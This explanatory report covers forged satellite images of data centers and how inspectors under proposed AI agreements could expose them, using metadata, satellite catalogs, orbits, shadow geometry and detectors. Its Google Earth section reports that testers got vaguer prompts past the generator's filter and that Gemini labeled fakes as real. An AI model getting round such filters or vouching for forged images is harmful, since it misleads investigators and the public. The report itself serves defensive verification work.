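# Fabricated satellite images of data centers and how independent imagery exposes them

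## What overhead images show about data centers, and how inspectors would use them

A fabricated satellite image looks as if a satellite took it but shows things that were never there. Image generators can now produce convincing overhead pictures of buildings, cooling plants and electrical substations. Data centers, which hold the computers that companies use to train and run AI, are a plausible subject for a forger. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would restrict how countries use large amounts of computing power for AI. Under some of these, a secret data center would be a serious breach, so a picture of one would amount to an accusation.

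No agreement of this kind is in force, and no inspectorate exists, but the proposals are detailed enough to show how a case might begin. Someone who works inside an organization, or claims to, tells an inspector (the person or body that checks whether parties keep the agreement) that the organization runs a data center it never declared, and attaches an overhead picture of the site. The inspector has to check separately whether the picture is genuine and whether the claim is true, because a real photograph of a warehouse can accompany a false claim, and an honest insider can pass on a picture fabricated by someone else and still be right about the site.

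The obvious remedy is to get images of the same place through a route that neither the accuser nor the accused controls. How much those images can settle depends on what is visible from orbit.

### Kinds of satellite image

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. In a 10-meter image, one pixel covers a square of ground 10 meters on a side; a 50-centimeter image divides the same square into 400 pixels. Resolution therefore determines what an analyst can identify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), the fullest public guide to what a data center looks like from above, gives an example from Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna was starting work on a data center. On October 14, 2024, a European Sentinel-2 satellite, whose 10-meter images are free, recorded the outline of the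 site and a dark line inside it, a sign of disturbed ground. A sharper image from a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

Both Ajman images were archived, meaning that a satellite operator or public program had taken them before anyone set out to check a claim. The alternative is tasking, or ordering an operator to take a new image of a chosen place. Archives let an inspector look back over months or years, and people outside government can get older images more easily than new ones, but only a new image can show the site's current state.

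Most satellite pictures that people see are optical images, which record reflected sunlight. They resemble photographs and need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic-aperture radar makes images by sending microwave pulses to the ground and recording their echoes, and it works at night and through cloud. Thermal images record emitted heat, which can suggest whether equipment is running, but they are coarser. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists considers uniquely sharp for a thermal satellite. The federation's guide relies on optical images and leaves thermal and radar images to future research.

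### What a large data center looks like from above

The guide covers "hyperscale" data centers, the largest class, with a power capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Most of its examples are American sites run by leading AI developers. An analyst needs images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or finer to identify the features below. The arrangement of these features varies considerably between companies and countries.

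| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Main hall | The largest building in the area, often with a pale, flat or gently sloping roof | A warehouse can have the same size and shape |
| Cooling towers | Rectangular clusters with round fan openings several feet across | Air-cooled sites do without them |
| Air-cooled chillers | Container-like boxes with grids of small fans | The fans become distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimeters |
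| Backup generators | Small, narrow rectangles in evenly spaced rows beside the hall, without fans | Apart from their spacing they have few marks of their own |
| Gas turbines for main power | Larger units in neat rows, with exhaust stacks that look circular | Many sites draw their power from plants elsewhere |
| Substation | An open gray lot with transformers, thin steel frames and metal bars | In hot, dry countries it may stand indoors; one nearby may serve a different customer |

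The hall is the least informative item on the list, because a distribution warehouse can cover as much ground under the same flat roof. Analysts can tell the two apart by looking at what surrounds the building. If they find only trucks and loading areas, it is probably a warehouse. A data center has to take in a great deal of electricity and get rid of the heat, and the equipment for both tends to sit outside. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the hall at Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, might not be recognizable by itself. It can be identified by the three substations, rows of gas turbines, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers around it.

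Telling a data center from other heavy industry is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that satellite images may not be enough to tell them apart, and suggest that cooling equipment may be the key difference. They also think imagery is unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from one that does other computing. The list of identifying features is public, and a forger can use it as easily as an analyst can, so correctly placed fans and generators are weak evidence that a submitted image is real.

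Satellite images are most useful for following construction. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" at Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and part of the foundation at the eastern end was still bare in August. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but the images still gave outsiders a way to test the company's claim. Images taken during construction can also show the floor layout before the roof covers it, which might let an analyst estimate how many rows of computers the hall will hold. Far less changes once the site is running. Cars in the parking lot suggest that staff are there but reveal little else.

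Overhead images can also show that a rule has been broken, if the rule concerns things that stand outdoors. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. By April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

### What the roof hides

An agreement on AI would mostly concern what is inside data centers. Overhead optical images can't show the number or type of chips in a finished hall, who is using them, or whether they are used for training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

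Public tracking of data centers shows roughly how much analysts have to infer beyond what they see in images. As of May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that maps the largest AI sites, had five high-resolution images of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, which Google makes no secret of. Epoch AI puts the site's current capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. It based that figure on the imagery, regulatory filings, a model that estimates power from cooling equipment, and data on which chips were available and how efficient they are. It also estimates the chip types, and it lists Google DeepMind as the likely user but labels this "speculative".

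According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the most useful sources besides satellite imagery are permit documents and company statements. An inspector could expect both to be missing or false for an undeclared site. A site's absence from Epoch AI's public map would not prove that it doesn't exist. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide as of November 2025.

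Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite imagery is of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is difficult to tell from the images how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their argument, agrees that optical images cannot show indoor hardware, but says they are still valuable for checking visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for roughly estimating a site's capacity.

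The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Heim and Pilz are right that a picture of a roof can't show whether a country has more chips than it declared. But a good image can show whether a large building with rows of generators stands at the coordinates an insider gave. Having those coordinates also makes up for one of the method's worst weaknesses, the difficulty of finding data centers from scratch. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even hyperscale ones that way, because the buildings may be too generic.

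### Satellites and insiders in proposals for AI agreements

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways countries might check on one another. Remote sensing and whistleblowers come first among the "national technical means", which a country can use without the suspected country's permission. The researchers are fairly hopeful about satellites, especially infrared ones, because computing equipment gives off heat that is hard to mask. As a precedent, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

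Scher and Thiergart put less weight on imagery. They would track AI chips from the factory onward, because they expect that a determined state could hide the buildings. They worry that a training run could be spread over many modest sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly an eighth of the power of the smallest facility that counts as hyperscale. Around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. They acknowledge that whistleblowers could expose a secret site that other methods miss.

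*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) ranks whistleblower programs above satellite images. Whistleblower programs are one of its six main layers of verification, along with others such as security features in chips and interviews with staff. Satellite images are one of 15 supplements, which the paper considers too narrow in scope or too easy to get around. This ranking is unsurprising, since Heim is a co-author. The paper does see an indirect benefit from satellites, because a state that puts a data center under water to avoid them may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and that company's employees could reveal the project.

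How useful each source is depends heavily on the size of the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates the methods by the number of chips at a site. For checking on other countries, it rates satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above and somewhat useful at 1,000, but gives it no rating at 100. It rates whistleblowers as very useful down to 16, close to the point at which the draft would require monitoring. These ratings are judgments that nobody has tested in the field. If they are about right, an insider could truthfully report a violation at a small site that satellite images could not confirm.

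The newest proposal, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), puts whistleblowers at the top of its list of ways to uncover covert projects. It also says that data centers and chips are the only ingredients of AI research with a notable physical footprint.

Article X of the draft treaty covers how tips about violations, including undeclared data centers, are handled. It exists in two versions, one in the text by Scher and colleagues and the other published as *Article X* on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, named after a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligent AI. Anyone who supplies credible information "in good faith" gets protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum. The executive council then reviews the information and may ask for more, drop the matter, or call a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short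 notice. The host country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.

The versions differ over who can stop an inspection. On the website, a majority of the council is enough. Scher and colleagues require consensus, and since the United States and China are the council's first members, either could block a visit to its own territory. Both texts cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, so a false alarm that led to a visit would use up one of them. The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have had the right to such inspections for decades but, according to Scher, have never used it.

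All of this is only proposed, and none of it directly addresses forged evidence. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade national technical means, such as building underground or pumping waste heat into a lake, but these all hide something real rather than fabricate evidence. Article X comes a little closer to addressing forgery, since a forger would presumably fail its good-faith test and lose its protection. But it does not explain how to establish that information is credible, make anyone responsible for authenticating images, or set a penalty for submitting a false one.

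In a footnote, Baker and colleagues note that financial rewards could tempt employees to make up allegations against their employers, and that one remedy is to pay only when independent evidence confirms the allegation. This would discourage employees from lying for money, but it would do little to stop a rival government from forging evidence to embarrass the accused country or get its own inspectors admitted, because that government does not need the reward.

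The natural time to check the picture is before the council votes. At that stage, Article X lets the council request additional information from countries inside or outside the treaty, and it sets no deadline for their answer. The 24-hour clock starts only when the council calls the inspection.

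## The kinds of false overhead image

A picture of a secret data center can be false in five ways, and each calls for a different check. In two of them, the image is exactly as the satellite recorded it, but the caption or the object on the ground is misleading.

| Kind | What it might look like in an allegation | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly generated scene | A hall, cooling towers and a substation in a landscape that exists nowhere | Archived imagery of the stated coordinates, which will show a different landscape |
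| Local edit of a real image | A real industrial park, with a hall and rows of generators added to an empty lot | A new image of the lot, or the original that the forger altered |
| Real image that AI has "enhanced" or colored | A real building beside which software has turned blurred boxes into neat rows of chillers | The satellite operator's original file |
| Real image with a false date or place | A declared data center in one country, captioned as a secret one in another | The scene identifier, then archived imagery of both places |
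| True image of a physical decoy | A warehouse with empty containers lined up beside it like generators | Radar and thermal images, or a visit |

A scene identifier is the catalog number that an operator gives to one image, taken by one satellite at one time.

One picture can belong to more than one row. The *Tehran Times*, for example, posted a picture of a wrecked American base in Qatar that was really an AI-altered image of a base in Bahrain, according to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*

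### Wholly generated scenes

In April 2021 Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and four colleagues published an experiment in which software generated a false satellite image of Tacoma, Washington. They trained the software on street maps of another city, each paired with a satellite image of the same ground, so that it learned how the mapped roads and buildings in that city tend to look from above. When they gave it a map of Tacoma, it produced a satellite-style picture of Tacoma with the other city's appearance.

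The researchers generated fake images of Tacoma in the style of Seattle, which has similar terrain and land use, and of Beijing, which doesn't. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reprinted the university's own account as *Deepfake Geography*, which shows one neighborhood in both styles. The Seattle version has low buildings and greenery, while the Beijing version has taller buildings that cast dark shadows. Both keep roughly the real roads and building positions. The researchers wanted to learn how to detect such images, and they warned that a casual viewer might blame the odd colors and shadows on poor image quality.

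Many newer generators work by diffusion. The model turns random noise, step by step, into something that resembles its training images, and a written description guides the result. Several research groups have adapted the method to satellite images and added map data as a second control, so the user can decide what goes where. Earlier models of this type, such as GeoSynth and CRS-Diff, rely on a detailed map of the whole scene. The model in *TerraDiT* (Sastry, Cher and colleagues, 2026) needs only a few points, each with a short label.

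The team trained the model on 2 million satellite images with a resolution of about 1 meter and labels from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. For each point, the model estimates how much ground the labeled object should cover and applies the label mainly to that area. Given two points, it drew one continuous canal. It generates an image in about 0.14 seconds, and training took the equivalent of less than a week on four Nvidia H100s.

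Such models have legitimate uses in urban design and environmental monitoring, and this one would work poorly for forging images of data centers. Its training images are only half as sharp as the 50-centimeter ones that analysts need to identify cooling towers or generators. It can also produce many different pictures from the same points, whereas a forger has to match one real place. General-purpose image generators are a greater worry. Zhao told SpaceNews in 2026 that systems like ChatGPT can now make highly realistic imagery of this kind, and called the change "a qualitative shift" from earlier techniques.

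An inspector should still be able to expose a wholly generated scene by comparing it with an older image of the stated coordinates, as long as the comparison goes beyond the street plan. Map data can give a false image the right roads, as it did for Tacoma, but it contains much less about individual trees, roof vents or worn patches in a field.

### The Google Earth feature

A forger who alters a real image avoids most of that problem. For about a day in the summer of 2026, Google offered an easy way to do this in Google Earth, its free atlas of satellite and aerial images. Journalists and investigators often use it to check what a place looks like.

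Google Earth's image-generation feature went live on Thursday, July 30. Google's announcement, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026), suggested that teachers could show Pompeii as it looked in 78 A.D. and that architects could fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops. Users zoomed in on a place, clicked "create image" and typed a description. According to Google's help page, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, the software then captured the map view as the starting image for Nano Banana 2, the company's image generator. Users could refine the result with further prompts.

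Henk van Ess, a Dutch researcher who specializes in online investigation, tried the feature on the day it appeared. He asked for refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR, whose *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) also describes the broadcaster's own test. It produced a fire on Kharg Island, the site of an Iranian oil terminal, and a flood around the US Capitol. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, made a collapsed Eiffel Tower and Russian tanks in Kyiv, according to BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*

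The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows two images of Russian missile silos side by side, one real and one made with Google's feature, for readers to tell apart. This test is the closest to a false data center allegation because a silo, like a data center, is a fixed installation that analysts identify from its layout and surroundings.

Not every result was convincing. PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone* describes asking for tanks on a nearby street and getting some as large as buildings. Regular users could make only a couple of images a day, but a government could easily have afforded a paid plan at $75 to $150 a month.

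Google at first defended the feature, saying it blocked "harmful topics", but BBC Verify found that slightly vaguer requests got through. Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* reports that the generator would still put a nuclear plant in Iran.

Google's other defense was that every image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools can detect. Users could check for it by asking Gemini, the company's chatbot, or by using Google Lens. Google also promised a visible watermark on its help page, but reports disagree about whether the images had one. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, says the images had only digital watermarks, while Tech Brew describes a visible Gemini mark that was easy to crop out.

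Critics said the invisible watermark failed too, but some of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. Van Ess posted a screen recording of his fake imagery, and a commercial detector rated it almost certainly real. Geoawesome's *Google shuts down Nano Banana image generation in Google Earth* notes that this doesn't show watermarks are easy to defeat, because different detectors measure different things. BOOM reports two results that are more damaging to Google. The company's own checking tool found no SynthID in van Ess's images, and BBC Verify got Gemini to label its fakes as real.

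BOOM doesn't say what kind of copy van Ess checked. The help page ruled out direct downloads, so images that circulated outside Google Earth were probably screenshots or recordings, and either can make a watermark harder to detect. The dispute matters less to an inspector than to the public, because a sensible forger would choose a generator that adds no watermark.

Google withdrew the feature on July 31, the day after the launch. In a statement quoted in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026), the company conceded that the public relies on Google Earth to show the world as it is. It said some users had shared screenshots that appeared to violate its policies, and that it was rolling the feature back while it worked on "stronger guardrails". A spokesperson also told Hong that the generated images had never been visible to other people in the main Google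 Earth. When Hong asked in August whether the feature would return, Google did not immediately answer. It does not appear to have relaunched the feature by early December 2026.

People can still make such pictures with other tools now that Google has withdrawn the feature. In *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* (2026), anlen and Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS acknowledge that other tools could achieve similar results. They add that people were doctoring satellite images long before the feature existed, as the investigative group Bellingcat showed after the downing of flight MH17 in 2014. They object that Google made faking images so easy, and did so inside a reference that investigators rely on. Jake Godin, a researcher at Bellingcat, told NPR that the feature was "just streamlining the process" and would therefore make fakes more common.

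The publicity also helps anyone who wants to dismiss a real image. Van Ess wrote that an official can now call a genuine photograph AI-generated without ever using the tool: "He needs everyone to know the tool exists." A government accused of hiding a data center could say the same of a genuine picture of it. An inspector therefore has to document the checks as carefully when a picture turns out to be real as when it turns out to be fake.

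### Why local edits are harder to expose

Van Ess said that a forgery made in Google Earth doesn't have to look convincing by itself because it "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on," as quoted in CTV News' *Google launches new satellite image AI tool alarming researchers*. This is partly because of the map's reputation and partly because of how investigators work. To confirm where someone took a picture, they match rooftops, curbs, tree lines and shadow angles against images they trust. This test quickly exposes an invented landscape, but a local edit passes because the features being matched are real, and checking more of them may only make an investigator more confident.

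A forger might add a large hall, a substation and two rows of generators to an empty lot in an image of a real industrial park. The neighboring warehouses, the highway and the river would all be in the right place, and the shadows outside the lot would match the date and hour of the original image. An inspector could check the rest of the image against a map and find it correct, because only the disputed buildings would be false.

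Archived imagery may not settle the matter either. If the latest archived image is a year old and shows an empty lot, the accuser can reply that the building went up afterward, and the inspector needs a new image. Frequent archived images are more useful, because a large hall and its cooling equipment take many months to build and the archive should show the stages in between. If the submitted picture shows a finished data center and an image from six weeks earlier shows grass, the submitted picture is almost certainly false.

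A forger can also use a local edit to remove something. The Federation of American Scientists worries that governments could ask image suppliers under their influence to make a sensitive site look ordinary. Such an edit would be harder to notice than the blurred patches some map services already put over military bases, which tend to draw attention to the bases.

A local edit has a weakness that a generated scene lacks, because an inspector may find the original. The two pictures will match outside the altered area in ways that two separate photographs never would. In the fake Bahrain image, every parked car is where it was in the Google Earth original, which was about a year old. Roads and buildings stay in place between photographs, but cars, puddles and piles of building material move, so an inspector who looks only at permanent features will miss this evidence.

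### Enhanced and colored images

On February 28, 2026, the first day of American strikes on Iran, the Chinese AI startup MizarVision posted a color image on X of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. SpaceNews reports that it looked strikingly like an image that Vantor, an American satellite operator, had released earlier that day. Vantor's image came from WorldView-1, which takes only black-and-white pictures. "They ran it through an AI program and colorized it," said Stephen Wood, senior director of Vantor's News Bureau. Wood had never seen anyone digitally alter one of the company's images without permission.

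SpaceNews carries no reply from MizarVision, so this account comes only from Vantor. It is plausible, because if the picture did come from WorldView-1, the colors cannot have come from the satellite.

The Konarak image falls somewhere between enhancement and forgery. By Vantor's account, MizarVision altered a real image of the burning ship. The colored version correctly showed that a ship was on fire at Konarak, but its colors were guesses. A black-and-white sensor records only how bright each patch of ground is, and brown soil can be as bright as green grass. A coloring program fills in likely colors based on the images in its training data.

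A coloring program that guesses wrong could make a data center look newer or older than it is, even if nobody meant to deceive. Bare soil around a building suggests recent construction, while established grass suggests that the building has stood for some time, and the program could show one as the other.

AI sharpening carries a greater risk because it can add shapes. For instance, the small fans on air-cooled chillers are too fine for a 50-centimeter image to show. Suppose an insider has such an image of a building with some blurred boxes beside it and sharpens it with an AI program. The program may draw neat grids of fans on boxes that are really shipping containers, and these invented fans would then be the most persuasive detail in the picture.

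The insider in this example is honest and may be right about the site, so a clumsy enhancement is much weaker evidence of bad faith than an added building. If the inspector can get the original file from the operator, that will settle the dispute over the fans, but the inspector will still have to find out what the boxes are.

### False captions and physical decoys

Giving a real image a false date or place takes no image software. An accuser could take an image of a data center that one country has declared and attach coordinates in another country. The hall, cooling towers and substation would all look right because they are real. A false date can do as much damage. If an agreement allowed data centers built before a certain day but banned new ones, an old construction image with a new date would make a permitted site look like a violation.

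Tests that look for altered pixels will find nothing wrong with such a picture, so the inspector has to establish when and where the satellite took it. Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* quotes van Ess's argument that dates make Google Earth's archive useful as evidence, because someone who knows when a picture was taken can prove when something appeared. A false location can be easy to catch when another image is available. Vantor compared its own image of the airport in Niamey, Niger, with one that news reports had used to show an attack there, and found that the image in the reports showed a different airport and had AI-generated smoke.

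A physical decoy is harder to deal with, because checking it against independent imagery can reinforce the error. If someone has lined up empty containers beside a warehouse to look like generators, a new optical image from an independent supplier will show the same containers. The inspector would then have two genuine images that seem to support a false conclusion.

A foreign rival would struggle to build a decoy on the accused country's territory, so the accused country is the more likely builder. Its government might fake evidence of its own violation to draw inspectors to an empty warehouse. Under the draft treaty, that visit would use up one of the country's 20 challenge inspections for the year. It would also embarrass the inspectors and make the next insider less credible. An employee who saw the site only from outside might sincerely report the decoy as a real data center.

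Inspectors also need to be careful with claims that something is a decoy. During the war in Iran, a satellite image that spread on Instagram, Threads and X seemed to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. The image was AI-generated, according to an Agence France-Presse report in the Taipei Times (2026). The coordinates printed on it were gibberish, and the news agency detected a SynthID watermark. A government with a real data center to protect would have a similar reason to fabricate evidence that the building was an empty shell.

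## First checks on the submitted picture

An inspector can make the first checks at a desk, without buying an image or alerting the accused country. A sensible order is to check where the picture came from, then whether the named satellite could have taken it, and finally whether the pixels show signs of forgery. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, a newsletter for online investigators, argues that the useful question is whether an image supports the claim attached to it. Inspecting the pixels answers only part of that question, so the inspector also needs to check the source, location and date.

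### The file and its source

The inspector should store the file as it arrived and work only on copies. Resaving a picture in an editor, or forwarding it through a messaging app, can compress it and strip the data stored with it. Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a "Real or Fake" Label* reports that cropping, recompression and screenshots also remove common traces of forgery. The inspector should then compute a hash of the original file, a short string of characters derived from its contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so anyone can later confirm that the stored file is the one the inspector received. The hash can't show whether the picture was already fake when it arrived.

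The next step is to ask the insider for the original file that the satellite operator delivered, the operator's name, the scene identifier and the capture time. SpaceNews reports that experienced operators supply all of this with each image, along with a record of its handling from order to delivery. Luke Fischer, chief executive of the image marketplace SkyFi, told the magazine that the task is now to verify how an image was produced and delivered rather than to trust what it shows.

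SkyFi's *How do I understand the metadata (meta.json) file?* describes the file that comes with an image bought there. The file gives the capture time in Greenwich Mean Time, the pixel size, the satellite's viewing angle, the height of the sun and a cloud percentage. The cloud percentage can mislead because it covers the whole strip that the satellite recorded, and the customer may have bought only a small, clear part of it. The entries should agree with one another. For instance, the sun's height follows from the place and time. But anyone can edit the file, which is plain text, and a forger can calculate the right values, so the inspector needs to compare it with the operator's records.

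A logo on a picture does not confirm its source. DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes an account on X that posted fake pictures of burning oil fields in Qatar using the stolen logos of MizarVision, the Chinese company in the dispute over the colored Konarak image. MizarVision had announced in February that any account under its name on X was an impostor, which casts doubt on whether the company itself posted the Konarak image. To confirm a source, an inspector should contact the company through an address found independently rather than through contact details that came with the picture.

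### When the insider has only a screenshot

An honest insider may be unable to provide the original file. It may be on a network that blocks copying, or the insider may have seen the picture only on a slide in a meeting. Sending the file could also be dangerous, because an order number or account name might identify the insider. A forger can give the same explanations, and benefits from sending only a screenshot because it lacks much of the evidence that would expose an edit.

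A missing source is weak evidence about the insider's honesty, but it gives the inspector fewer ways to check the picture. The picture should therefore carry less weight until other evidence supports it. A screenshot shows only that the picture existed in some form when someone took the screenshot.

An insider who can't safely send the original file might still read out the scene identifier, or the date and operator's name in the margin. The inspector can use those details to search the operator's catalog. Searching a wide area and several dates would be safer than asking the operator who bought a particular image, because the answer could lead back to the insider.

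Even a poor copy can contain enough information to identify its source. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a picture of a damaged launch pad in Iran. It was a snapshot of a printed photograph, with the camera's flash reflected in it. The picture had no satellite label, and it was so sharp that some experts suspected a drone or a spy plane had taken it. Boise State Public Radio's *Amateurs Identify U.S. Spy Satellite Behind President Trump's Tweet* (2019) describes how hobbyists traced it to USA 224, a classified American satellite. Michael Thompson, a graduate student, searched a database of satellites that amateurs track with backyard telescopes and found that USA 224 had flown over the site shortly after the accident.

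Marco Langbroek, a satellite tracker in the Netherlands, then used the shape of the launch pad to work out the viewing angle. A circle seen at an angle looks like an ellipse, and the flatter the ellipse, the lower the viewer is above the horizon. The pad's shape matched the view from USA 224 at about 2:14 p.m. local time. He and another researcher, Christiaan Triebert, also estimated the time from the shadows of towers around the pad, and the results differed by about two minutes. Melissa Hanham, an imagery expert who had doubted that a satellite took the picture, found the analysis persuasive. A round storage tank near a suspected data center could be used in the same way.

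### Looking up the scene

If the insider can supply a scene identifier, the inspector should look it up in the operator's catalog. Vantor, formerly Maxar, gives each image in its standard collections an identifier that is unique across all its satellites, according to its *STAC Item Example*. Vantor's *Discover Online Help* describes how customers can search the archive by place, date, cloud cover, viewing angle and sun elevation. The archive goes back to 1999 and exceeds 125 petabytes, according to NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026).

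The catalog entry should cover the coordinates in the allegation and match the stated time. Even a perfect match doesn't prove the picture is genuine, because a forger can copy a real identifier from the catalog and attach it to an altered picture. The inspector has to get the operator's copy of that scene and overlay the two pictures. If someone has added a hall to an empty lot, the operator's copy will show the empty lot. This comparison exposes a local edit more directly than any other check in this section, and it is the main reason to press for the identifier.

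A search can fail even when the image is genuine. The insider may have miscopied a digit, or given a reseller's order number instead of the operator's identifier. The inspector may also be searching too small a collection. Vantor hosts its newest images online only if they were taken within 35 degrees of straight down and have no more than 35 percent cloud cover, or 50 percent near the equator. A genuine image that is cloudier or more slanted could therefore be missing. Maxar's *Using Imagery Catalogs* also lists a field labeled "Is Private", which suggests that some images are not open to every user. An inspector who finds nothing should ask the operator to search its full records before concluding that the scene doesn't exist.

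### Whether the satellite could have taken it

The inspector can also check the stated time against the satellite's orbit. Orbital data usually comes from a two-line element set, a standard block of numbers that describes the orbit at a given moment. Software uses the set to calculate where the satellite was shortly before or after that moment. The results become less accurate as the gap in time grows, so the inspector needs a set from close to the stated date.

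A satellite 600 kilometers up that tilts its camera by 35 degrees can photograph places a little over 400 kilometers to either side of its path. If its orbit puts it 2,000 kilometers from the site at the stated time, it did not take the picture then. But the insider may have given the wrong time. The satellite passes over the ground at roughly 7 kilometers per second, so giving local time instead of Greenwich Mean Time can put its calculated position on the other side of the world. The inspector should try the obvious time zones before treating the mismatch as suspicious.

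A picture can also be one that the credited satellite could not have taken. WorldView-1, which took Vantor's Konarak image, has a resolution of 41 centimeters when it looks straight down, according to NASA. That is too coarse to show the small fans on air-cooled chillers, so a picture credited to WorldView-1 that shows each fan clearly must contain detail from somewhere else, perhaps from AI sharpening. NASA also lists two older satellites, QuickBird and Ikonos, as no longer active, so neither could have photographed a data center built in 2026.

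These checks are better at exposing mistakes than at proving a picture genuine. Orbits and camera specifications are public, so a forger can name a real satellite and a time when it passed overhead. The hobbyists in the Iranian case had stronger evidence because they matched both the viewing angle and the shadows to a single pass without being told which satellite took the picture.

### The shadow check

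Shadows give a rough test of the date and time. On level ground, the length of a building's shadow is its height divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation, which is the sun's angle above the horizon:

shadow length = height ÷ tan(elevation)

The elevation depends on the latitude, the date and the solar time, which is measured so that the sun is highest at noon:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

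The declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon. It ranges from 23.4 degrees north on June 21 to 23.4 degrees south, or minus 23.4, on December 21. The hour angle is 15 degrees for each hour before or after noon.

A satellite might photograph a 15-meter data center hall at 35 degrees north at 10:30 solar time, when the hour angle is 22.5 degrees. Many imaging satellites pass over at about this time because their orbits bring them over a given latitude at nearly the same solar time on each daylight pass.

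| Date | Sun's elevation | Shadow of a 15-meter hall | Direction of the shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 21 | 67 degrees | About 6 meters | West-northwest |
| March or September equinox | 49 degrees | About 13 meters | Northwest |
| December 21 | 28 degrees | About 28 meters | North-northwest |

In a 50-centimeter image, the shadow would be about 13 pixels long in June and 57 in December, so an accuser who relabeled a June picture as a December one would be easy to catch. Maxar's catalog can make the comparison simpler because it lists the sun's azimuth, or compass direction, for each image. A shadow on level ground should point directly away from the sun.

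The shadow's length is useful only if the inspector knows the height of the building. A 13-meter shadow fits a 15-meter hall at the equinox, but it also fits a 31-meter building in June or a 7-meter one in December. If the ground slopes down at 5 degrees in the direction of the shadow, the hall's December shadow grows from 28 meters to 34, and if it slopes up at the same angle, the shadow shrinks to 24.

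A slanted view causes another problem, because the building hides some of the ground behind it. If the satellite is on the same side of the hall as the sun and views it from 30 degrees off vertical, the hall will hide nearly 9 meters of ground on its far side, including the whole June shadow. An analyst who measures the shadow from the edge of the roof instead of the base of the wall will also get the wrong length.

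The direction of a shadow is often more useful than its length because it doesn't depend on the building's height. The inspector can also compare the disputed hall with its neighbors without knowing the date. On level ground, all vertical walls and poles should cast shadows in the same direction, and a building twice as tall as another should cast a shadow twice as long. If the hall's shadow points in a different direction from its neighbors' shadows, that is strong evidence of an edit.

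But the shadow check can't distinguish one year from another. A picture taken on June 21, 2024 has the same shadows as one taken at the same hour on June 21, 2026, and a dispute about a data center may be entirely about the year. Most shadow lengths also fit two dates in the same year, one on each side of the solstice. A careful forger can pass the check by using a free sun calculator, or by copying a building and its shadow from elsewhere in the same picture.

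### Software that looks for generated images

The inspector may also run the picture through a detector, a program trained on many real and generated images to tell them apart. The European Space Agency's *Verisat.AI* describes one made for satellite images, which gives a confidence score and marks suspicious areas. The agency, which supported the project, reported in August 2025 that the prototype was more than 95 percent accurate at detecting AI-generated satellite images.

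A detector's measured accuracy depends on the test images. According to the review of earlier work in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), detectors of all the main types do worse on images from generators they haven't encountered, and most return a score without explaining it. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that a larger training set doesn't fix the weakness on unfamiliar generators if it covers too little of what generators can produce. They searched for unusual outputs that fool a detector and trained it on those, which improved its results on unfamiliar generators.

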